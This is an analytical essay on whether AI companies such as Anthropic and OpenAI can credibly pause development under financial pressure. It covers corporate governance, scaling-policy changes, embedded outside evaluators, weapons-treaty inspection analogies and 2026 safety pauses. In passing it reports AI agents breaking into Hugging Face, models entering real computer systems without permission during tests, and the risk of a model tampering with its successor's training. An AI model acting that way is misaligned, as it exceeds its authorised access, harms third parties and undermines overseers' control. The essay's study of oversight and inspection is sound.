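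A public benefit corporation has less to fear. This is a for-profit company whose founding document names some public purpose, and its directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects. Anthropic is one. Its purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) records. Its directors could abandon a lucrative model and point to that sentence. Before selling shares to the public in 2026, the company warned investors that it might delay or abandon opportunities for this reason, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

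But the form permits restraint without requiring it. Directors who weigh all three interests and decide to go ahead have also done their duty. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing, and in a listed company they need to own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The people who would suffer most from a catastrophe have no such right unless they are shareholders, so the harm to them remains an externality.

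### Where the pressure comes from

An AI company has to commit money to chips and data centers long before it knows how good the resulting models will be. Anthropic had agreed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to a November 2026 company filing cited in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Of this, $69.8 billion was due within 12 months, more than a year's revenue at the company's third-quarter rate ($16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year).

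A pause in training would not end Anthropic's computing bills. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that most of the company's cloud contracts cannot be canceled. An S-1 is the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion whether or not it uses the computers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that it has also agreed to pay SpaceXAI, a competitor, about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised capacity is running. During a pause, Anthropic could use the machines to serve customers or do safety research, but it signed for this much capacity because it expected to sell far more than it does now.

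But Anthropic has enough cash that a pause of a few months would not bankrupt it. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. In November it expected about $79.4 billion from its public offering, and The Tech Portal reports another $26 billion from a private sale of shares. The total is roughly $237 billion, before subtracting what it has spent since September. That is more than three times what it must pay under these contracts in the coming year.

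A long pause might leave Anthropic unable to pay for what it has already ordered, because it has to keep growing to meet those commitments. After the first year, $825.6 billion of them remain. If they fell due evenly over the next nine years, Anthropic would owe about $92 billion a year, roughly a third more than its present revenue.

How badly a pause hurts a company therefore depends on how quickly its customers leave. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's models lost ground to OpenAI's in the third quarter of 2026 and that this was one reason Anthropic's growth slowed. Its revenue was still 47 percent higher than in the second quarter. Falling behind for a few months seems to have slowed the company's growth without reducing its total revenue. Missing several generations of models would be more dangerous, as the makers of outdated speech recognition software found in Kurzweil's example.

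Some of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offering price, and each has a contract to sell it more than $100 billion of computing. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC, which design or make chips, bought shares in the private sale. If Anthropic stopped growing, these companies could lose money on their shares and lose future orders. Amazon and Google hold stock that normally carries no vote, but they still have influence because Anthropic depends on their data centers.

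Employees own shares too, and the public offering may change how much a pause would cost them. Most existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days to sell, although employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings right away. A pause during those months could lower the share price before most of the staff had sold. Afterward, employees who have sold some of their shares will have less to lose, so the financial pressure against a pause could ease.

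Outsiders can check some of the sums at stake much better than others. Anthropic's revenue comes from its filing, and *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) gives a figure of $2.5 billion for the same months of 2025. OpenAI is still private, and its $852 billion valuation is the company's own figure from a March 2026 funding round, according to WNYC's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*. The figures for OpenAI's next round come only from press reports. The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* cites CNBC's unnamed sources for a valuation of $1.25 trillion. By December 1 the company was seeking no more than $20 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

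| Sum | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic's public offering, November 2026 | $81.3 billion | Offering price of $83 a share |
| Anthropic's value, counting stock options and similar rights | About $1.5 trillion at the offering price, about $2 trillion at the first trade | Market prices |
| OpenAI's value, March 2026 | $852 billion | Company statement |
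| OpenAI's unfinished funding round | Up to $20 billion, at a value of $1.25 trillion | Press reports, partly from unnamed sources |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Most of that was an accounting charge caused by the rise in the company's value, so the loss is a poor guide to whether Anthropic can pay its bills.

Investors do not always push a company to go faster. Rai (2026), in *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn*, summarizes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but that some investors balked, partly because they doubted that spending on data centers would pay off. These investors may slow the company, but out of concern for their returns, so a cheaper way of training dangerous models would presumably reassure them.

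Altman had already ruled out a public offering in 2026, telling Fortune in September that it would be "ill-advised" because OpenAI needed more time for safety. Safety may have been his real reason, but a company struggling to get the price it wants also has a financial reason to wait.

Anthropic's warnings did not put investors off. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company's filing lists the risk that its models will develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less because of the company's public purpose. Yet the shares sold for more than the company had projected and opened 34 percent above that price. Either the buyers accepted that Anthropic might give up profit for safety, or they did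 not expect it to do so very often, and the price alone does not show which.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most valuable work better than people. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

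The promise would have reduced the pressure to race, because a company that joins its rival has no reason to cut corners to beat it. But OpenAI would have judged for itself whether the rival was careful enough and close enough to building AGI. It also did not promise to stop if its own work became too dangerous. This was not relinquishment in Joy's sense, because someone would still have built AGI.

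The same charter committed OpenAI to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", which would take more money than donors were likely to give. So in 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investment but capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on $10 million, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explained that without a cap, the company might try to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophic.

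The cap was weaker than it sounds. An investor whose stake had grown fortyfold would want more growth just as much as an investor without a cap, and would lose interest only near the limit. A cap this high removes the incentive to gamble for returns beyond it, but the returns it allows are large enough to start a race.

OpenAI's nonprofit board still controlled the company and had no duty to maximize profit. The company advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and to colleagues who wanted to follow him. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft's offer made that threat much more credible. The board gave in and reinstated Altman, and three of the four directors who had dismissed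 him lost their seats.

A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI found that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from concern about safety or the pace of development. But a board that wanted to stop a dangerous model would have needed the cooperation of the same employees and investor.

Investors also helped change the company's structure. In March 2025 OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese company SoftBank, which said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that part of the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation,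 kept control and received a stake worth about $130 billion at the time.

The attorneys general obtained conditions from OpenAI that go well beyond what public benefit corporations normally accept. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance, and they can take it to court if it breaks its commitments.

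The safety committee formally has the kind of power a company would need to keep a promise to stop. But the foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI, so a long halt could cost it tens of billions of dollars that it plans to spend on good causes. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began. And halting a release may come too late if a model does harm during training or testing.

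Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement around the time of the restructuring. The change matters more at OpenAI than it would at most companies because directors must consider the mission when they decide questions of safety, although the committee's power to halt a release is more important than the wording.

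OpenAI left its promise to step aside out of the principles it published in April 2026, according to Euronews (2026). Altman had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that drives people to do crazy things, and that the remedy is to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. This is nearly the opposite of Joy's view, since Joy feared what would happen when everyone had the technology. By April 2026, keeping the promise would have meant asking investors in a company valued at $852 billion to help a competitor win. There is no public evidence that any of them asked OpenAI to drop it, though they probably did not regret the change.

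Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued in 2024 to challenge its turn toward profit. He wanted a court to undo the 2025 restructuring, remove Altman and award $150 billion in damages, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. In May 2026 a jury decided in less than two hours that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, leaving one antitrust question open, and Musk said he would appeal. The case therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

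At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers showed that Musk had agreed in 2018 that the organization probably needed a for-profit arm with major investors, as SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports. Although he accused the other founders of enriching themselves, he too had thought that donations would not pay for the computers.

### Anthropic's trust and its promise to pause

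Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and tried to protect it from its investors with two special shares that give control to people other than the public shareholders. The seven co-founders jointly hold one, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, so public shareholders could lose a vote on a pause even if they all opposed it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the other, which lets it choose four of the seven directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company.

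This is a strong defense against one kind of pressure, but the $69.8 billion due to suppliers in the coming year has to be paid however the votes are divided.

The trust also has no direct power to stop a model or dismiss the chief executive. It would have to replace directors and rely on the new ones to act. Its trustees might then meet the same resistance that OpenAI's board met in 2023. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and that it looks designed more for good corporate governance than for AI safety. In October 2026 its four trustees were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Though capable, they would have to rely on others to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

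For now, the founders matter most. Each holds about 240 million shares, worth around $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80 percent of them. That would leave each with about $4 billion, so a further rise in the price should make little difference to how they live. But a founder who expects to give away $16 billion to fight disease might still see a long pause as taking money from the sick.

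In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Unlike OpenAI's promise, this one applied to the danger of Anthropic's own models and did not depend on what any rival was doing.

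On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", which could result in "a world that is less safe" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost reports that the company also complained that governments had come to care more about competitiveness and growth than about safety. Instead of the pause, the policy now has a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and some outside review.

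That month, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes the promise weakest in a close race, when companies have the most reason to neglect safety. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, titled its article *The end of voluntary pauses*.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but he credited it for saying so openly instead of quietly breaking the promise later. That seems fair, since a company that drops a commitment in public at least lets its employees and customers respond. But the change also shows that the original promise guaranteed little, because the company could remove it once it no longer wanted to be bound.

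Anthropic had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in the same month that it changed the policy, and itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that the company was worth more each time it weakened the policy than it had been before. This is only weak evidence that money caused the change, because Anthropic's valuation was rising so fast that almost any change would have come at a higher one. The company's own explanation is enough to account for what it did. Anthropic had promised to hold back, and it gave the competition version of the profit objection as its reason for changing its mind.

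That explanation is still stronger than it needs to be. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, not just that it might achieve little if its rivals carried on. In Gan's model, a single lab that slows down still reduces the risk, though much less than a common rule would. A pause does net harm only if the company loses some influence that was making the others safer.

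### The case for staying at the frontier

Both companies have relied on this idea from early on. OpenAI put it in the same charter that promised to step aside, and Anthropic's founders believed that they could lead on safety only if they also led in technology and sales. The idea deserves to be taken seriously. Some dangerous behavior may appear only in the most capable models, and OpenAI says its best safety work has come from using them. A leading company can also influence the law. According to GovAI, voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for AI legislation in California, New York and the European Union. A company that had left the field in 2022 would probably have had less influence on that legislation.

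The argument justifies racing however dangerous the technology becomes, because a company that is behind has to catch up to gain influence and a company in the lead has to stay there to keep it. Every developer can also make the argument about every other. If five companies each believe they are more responsible than the rest, all five will race, each sincerely thinking it is making the race safer. If Gan is right that each extra racer adds to the danger, a new company would also have to make its rivals much safer just to offset the danger it adds by joining.

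Anthropic could reply that it intends to use its influence to get a rule that binds everyone. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down and argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, he said the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

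The filing for the same offering is less reassuring. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. He also thinks the company's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. These positions are consistent if the company fears only its competitors. But a company that just wanted the money could say the same things, and would never have to act on them unless the whole industry came under a common rule.

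One way to tell the difference would be for the company to name in advance a danger so great that it would stop even if its rivals did not. Anthropic's original policy came close to this, so removing the pause was a loss. The argument from influence is a fairly good reason for a careful company not to leave the field permanently. It is a much weaker reason to rule out a three-month pause, because Anthropic has enough money to cover more than three years of payments at the coming year's level and could start again if nobody followed.

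## Inspection against trade secrets

A company's promise to stop at a named level of danger would do little to reassure its rivals unless an outsider could check that it had stopped. Joy wanted inspectors to do this and expected companies to resist them to protect proprietary information. Drug companies did resist when governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. But chemical companies asked the US Senate to approve a treaty that let inspectors into their plants, so industries with trade secrets do not always fight inspection.

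### What an inspector has to see

According to Joy, verification gets harder in proportion to "the difficulty of distinguishing relinquished from legitimate activities". For example, the same steel tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a biological weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention bans microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, but does not list forbidden microbes or machines, so an inspector who finds a tank full of bacteria still has to work out what they are for.

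To do that, she would want to know which strain the plant grows, what it feeds the bacteria, how much it produces and who buys the product. A competitor would like to know the same things. Companies often patent a drug but keep some details of its manufacture secret, because a patent has to describe the invention in public. A few living cells carried out on a swab might also let a competitor grow a strain that a company spent years engineering to make a lot of a valuable protein.

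After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors in Iraq visited Al Hakam, a plant that the government described as an animal feed factory but that had made anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin for weapons. The inspectors had far wider powers than any company would willingly give a foreign official, yet Iraq did not admit to an offensive program until July 1995. Some of the best evidence came from suppliers' records, which showed that Iraq had imported tens of tons of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Inspectors barred from seeing commercial records would have missed this evidence.

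### The biological weapons protocol

Governments began negotiating an inspection protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in 1995, and the Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, circulated a complete draft of about 200 pages in March 2001. Each country would have declared the sites on its territory most relevant to the convention, such as biodefense facilities, maximum-containment laboratories and vaccine plants. A new international organization would have chosen some of these sites at random and sent a small team for a short visit, with two weeks' notice. The host government would have decided how much the team could see.

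The draft reserved tougher inspections for suspected violations. A country could have asked for an investigation of a particular facility, and the investigation would have gone ahead if a majority of the organization's executive council voted for it.

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the trade association for large drug companies in the United States, was willing to accept investigations when there was good evidence of a violation, but it opposed routine visits. Its members feared that foreign inspectors would pass on what they saw to competitors or to their own governments. They also worried that a visit could interrupt sterile production, and that news of weapons inspectors at a vaccine plant would damage a company's reputation even if the inspectors found nothing. Russian officials had visited Pfizer sites in the United States in 1994 under an arrangement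 with the American and British governments, and industry representatives later cited the visits as a warning.

Britain and several other countries held practice visits at commercial plants and reported that companies could protect their secrets. The visits are useful evidence, but they could not test the companies' main fear, theft by inspectors, because a friendly team has no reason to steal.

On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other countries that the United States would not accept the draft and that no changes to the text could fix it. He said the draft "would put national security and confidential business information at risk". He also said it would neither verify compliance nor do much to deter a country that wanted biological weapons.

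The technical objection does not depend on anyone's profits. A government with a secret program would probably leave the site out of its declaration, and two weeks might be long enough to clean up a site it had declared. Supporters of the draft could answer that visits would still make cheating riskier, because a government would have to keep its story consistent from one year to the next.

The military objection was that visitors to biodefense laboratories might learn where the country's defenses were weak. The United States had secret projects to protect that most negotiators did not know about. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that American agencies had built a small germ factory from commercial equipment and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, in order to study the threat. Officials also feared that other countries would use the protocol to attack export controls on biological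 equipment.

Scholars of the negotiations do not usually treat industry as the deciding factor in their failure. Kenneth Ward, writing in the Nonproliferation Review in 2004, traced the failure to the original mandate for the talks, which hid a disagreement among Western governments about whether anyone could verify the convention. Jez Littlewood, who called the protocol a failed revolution in his 2005 book, also looked beyond American companies to disputes among the negotiating countries.

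They seem right about the final decision. If PhRMA had dropped its objections in 2001, the Bush administration would still have had its technical and military ones. Companies probably had more influence earlier, on the draft's contents. American negotiators resisted random visits for years, partly on the industry's behalf, and the visits in the final draft were short, announced in advance and under the host's control. Those limits protected business secrets but also made it easier for the United States to argue that the visits would catch nobody.

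### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, international inspectors visit private plants that make or use certain chemicals. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade group, lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty, and the Senate did so by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, days before it took effect.

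Trade was part of the reason. Three years after the treaty took effect, its members had to stop trading some of these chemicals with countries that had not joined. The association estimated that American companies could lose about $600 million a year in export sales if the United States did not join. The trade rules reversed the usual competitive pressure, because companies in countries outside the treaty would lose customers.

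The industry also wanted to escape its association with chemical weapons. Western companies had sold Iraq chemicals and equipment that it used to make poison gas in the 1980s, and governments had responded with export controls that differed from country to country. Many companies preferred one set of rules for everyone to a growing number of national restrictions.

Chemical companies had years to shape the inspections. Their representatives advised negotiators during the 1980s and met government officials at a 1989 conference in Canberra, and the companies let teams try out inspections at working plants. Drug companies had a smaller part in designing the biological protocol, and PhRMA spent much of its effort opposing visits.

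Chemical companies also had less to hide from an inspector. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, based on how dangerous they are as weapons or weapon ingredients and how much industry uses them. An inspector at an ordinary plant mostly needs to know whether it makes a listed chemical, how much, and whether any has gone missing. Phosgene, for example, was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics, so a competitor learns very little from hearing that a plastics company uses it.

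When inspectors come close to a real secret, the treaty allows managed access, which means the host can limit what they see but must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. The rules are most detailed for challenge inspections, in which one country accuses another. Suppose inspectors want to enter a building where a company uses a secret catalyst. Managers can put away papers, log off computers, cover the control panel, and ask the inspectors to pick a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If the inspectors take a sample, the company can insist that the analysis show only whether listed chemicals are present. The instrument's software compares the sample with a library of those chemicals and hides everything else, so the inspectors can confirm that there is no nerve agent without learning what the catalyst is.

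The draft biological protocol also allowed managed access, so the technique alone cannot explain why the two industries reacted differently. Managed access is less useful in biology. A test can detect the anthrax bacterium without revealing anything else, but a laboratory may have the bacterium for vaccine research, and the inspector would need to see that research. Drug companies also had little to gain from the protocol, because they could already sell their products almost anywhere and the draft contained no trade penalty as strong as the one in the chemical treaty.

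Chemical companies may also have accepted inspections because the requirements were fairly light. The Senate attached a condition that no sample taken in the United States could leave the country for analysis. More than 25 years after the treaty took effect, no member had requested a challenge inspection. Syria joined in 2013 but kept part of its arsenal hidden. Still, inspectors confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, and the chemical industry has tolerated thousands of plant inspections.

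### Outside evaluators at AI companies

To check whether an AI company has slowed down or stopped, an inspector would need to know which models it is training, how much computing power each one takes and how its unreleased models perform. Testing finished products would not be enough. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a model can do serious damage inside the company long before its release, for instance by tampering with its successor's training. Apollo adds that tests just before release could not have prevented the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

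This information is worth a great deal to competitors. A drug company that steals a rival's strain still has to build a plant and win approval to sell the product, but an AI company that already has the chips might need only a few sentences about which training method works. Dual use is also at least as difficult in AI as in biology. The same training can make a model better at both writing software and breaking into computers, so an inspector cannot look for a listed ingredient.

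In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported that month. The White House accord at the end of September also called for outside evaluation but did not explain how it should work. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But as late as October 5 both companies wanted strict control over publication, according to unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe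 all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

Ten days later, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters reported the terms in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what they cover.

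OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes most of the terms, and *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports some additional restrictions.

| Evaluator | What it may examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's risk assessment teams can see | No model architecture or customer data; narrow redactions |
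| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a company risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records of suspicious behavior, for four months | OpenAI can withhold information to protect intellectual property and chooses which employees Apollo may interview |
| METR, at OpenAI | Saved versions of a model and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
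| Transluce, at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks from early December | No publishing of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI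 replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The restriction on Transluce is the most troubling for Joy's purposes, because the public would learn nothing from its report about a dangerous, unreleased OpenAI model. Transluce will, however, give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which can halt a release. This is a little like managed access, since people with the power to act see everything and competitors do not. But a long halt would be costly for the foundation, so its committee has more reason to hesitate than an international inspector would.

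Anthropic has gone further. In a project that began before the September commitments, METR studied the company's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

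METR nevertheless found that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated how much the company's work was speeding up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator can therefore keep a company's secrets and still contradict it in public, although readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

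Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Both reasons may be true. Joy wanted to limit the spread of dangerous knowledge, and a faster way to train AI could well be dangerous knowledge. But because secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, the company is a poor judge of which redactions the public needs. METR has seen the redacted material, so its right to object is a valuable check.

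METR takes no payment from the companies, but it needs their permission to get in. It investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. Reuters reports that the two groups admitted that worry about deterring companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted their report. An inspector with a legal right of entry would not have this worry.

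### Inspection without an invitation

The European Union has given itself such a right under its AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and information from companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can ask for access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine. The officials and experts can see trade secrets but must keep them confidential. The main gap is that these duties apply only to models on the European market, so a company that kept a dangerous model for its own use in California might owe the Commission very little information about it.

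Some researchers would rather inspect the computers than the models. For now, training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialized chips in data centers that use enormous amounts of electricity, which gives inspectors something to look for. Joy and McGinnis had both expected AI research to need no large facilities.

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed a way to inspect the chips. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was working on, a short number that changes if the model changes but does not reveal the model's contents. The company would keep a log of how it trained each model. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and check that every fingerprint matched a model in the log. They would then repeat small parts of the training, on machines that both they and the company trusted, to confirm that the log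 was accurate. This would show them how much computing power had gone into each model without their taking a copy of it.

Inspectors can detect a large violation by checking a small sample of chips. Suppose a company uses 5 percent of the chips in a data center for a forbidden training run, and each of those chips carries evidence of it. A random sample of 60 chips has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the company uses only 0.5 percent of its chips, the chance falls to about 26 percent, and inspectors would have to examine about 600 chips to raise it to 95 percent. They would also have to know where all the chips were, so Shavit's plan depends on tracking chips from the few factories that make them. The plan was still a proposal in December 2026.

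The dual-use problem remains even if inspectors check chips, because the chips that train a model can also run it for customers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever worked, so much of the computing goes into producing answers, as it does when customers use the model. If a rule allowed a company to serve customers but not to train, inspectors might have to examine its software to tell the two apart. A limit on computing power would also have to fall over time, as better methods let companies train equally dangerous models with fewer chips.

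Evaluators have secrets too, because a company that sees the questions in a safety test can train its model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues for protecting both sides and explores using cryptography and secure hardware to do it. In one arrangement, the company would load its model and the evaluator would load its test into a computer that neither could look inside, and only the score would come out. Like the chemical inspectors' instrument, this works well when the evaluator knows in advance exactly what to ask, such as whether a model can carry out a particular attack. It is less useful when the evaluator has to read records and talk to employees to find out what to ask, as METR did at Anthropic.

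## What happened when AI companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped some of their research for safety reasons by the autumn of 2026, when outside evaluators were only beginning to work inside the companies. No law required them to stop, and neither had a promise that its rivals would do the same. These stops are the most direct test so far of the claim that companies will not restrain themselves when a fortune is at stake.

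### The first pauses

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. In early August, OpenAI found signs that Astra, an unreleased model, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. It said on August 7 that it would slow Astra's development until it had better safeguards, as its safety policy required. A White House official said OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

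On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models the company meant to release. The pause seems to have ended by then. Right after the break-in, OpenAI had also stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

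Smaller training runs continued while the largest one was on hold, and Fortune (2026) reports that work on customer products also continued. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is very little for a company of its size. The monitoring OpenAI added may cost more over time. The company estimated that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing as the activity being monitored, so monitoring $50 million of computing would cost another $10 million.

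OpenAI stopped without knowing that its closest competitor would. Four days before OpenAI's August 18 announcement, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This counts against the strictest version of the competition argument, in which a company cannot slow down at all until its rivals do. Altman told Time that getting safety right was more important than "any company's momentum", Forkast reports. But OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, less than a month after announcing the slowdown. By then it had concluded that the model was as dangerous as it had suspected, so it added safeguards and limited who could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

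Anthropic also paused some work after its models entered real computer systems without permission during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which the company published on August 31, 2026, describes these pauses. Anthropic had paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. For several weeks it had also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practices tasks. By then the evaluations and most of the training had resumed with new monitoring, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a person to review them.

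Anthropic seems to have kept these pauses to itself until they were mostly over, so it probably didn't stop in order to look responsible. But in Fudenberg and Koh's models, one company's stop can persuade another to follow only if the other finds out soon enough. OpenAI could not have responded to a pause it learned about a month later.

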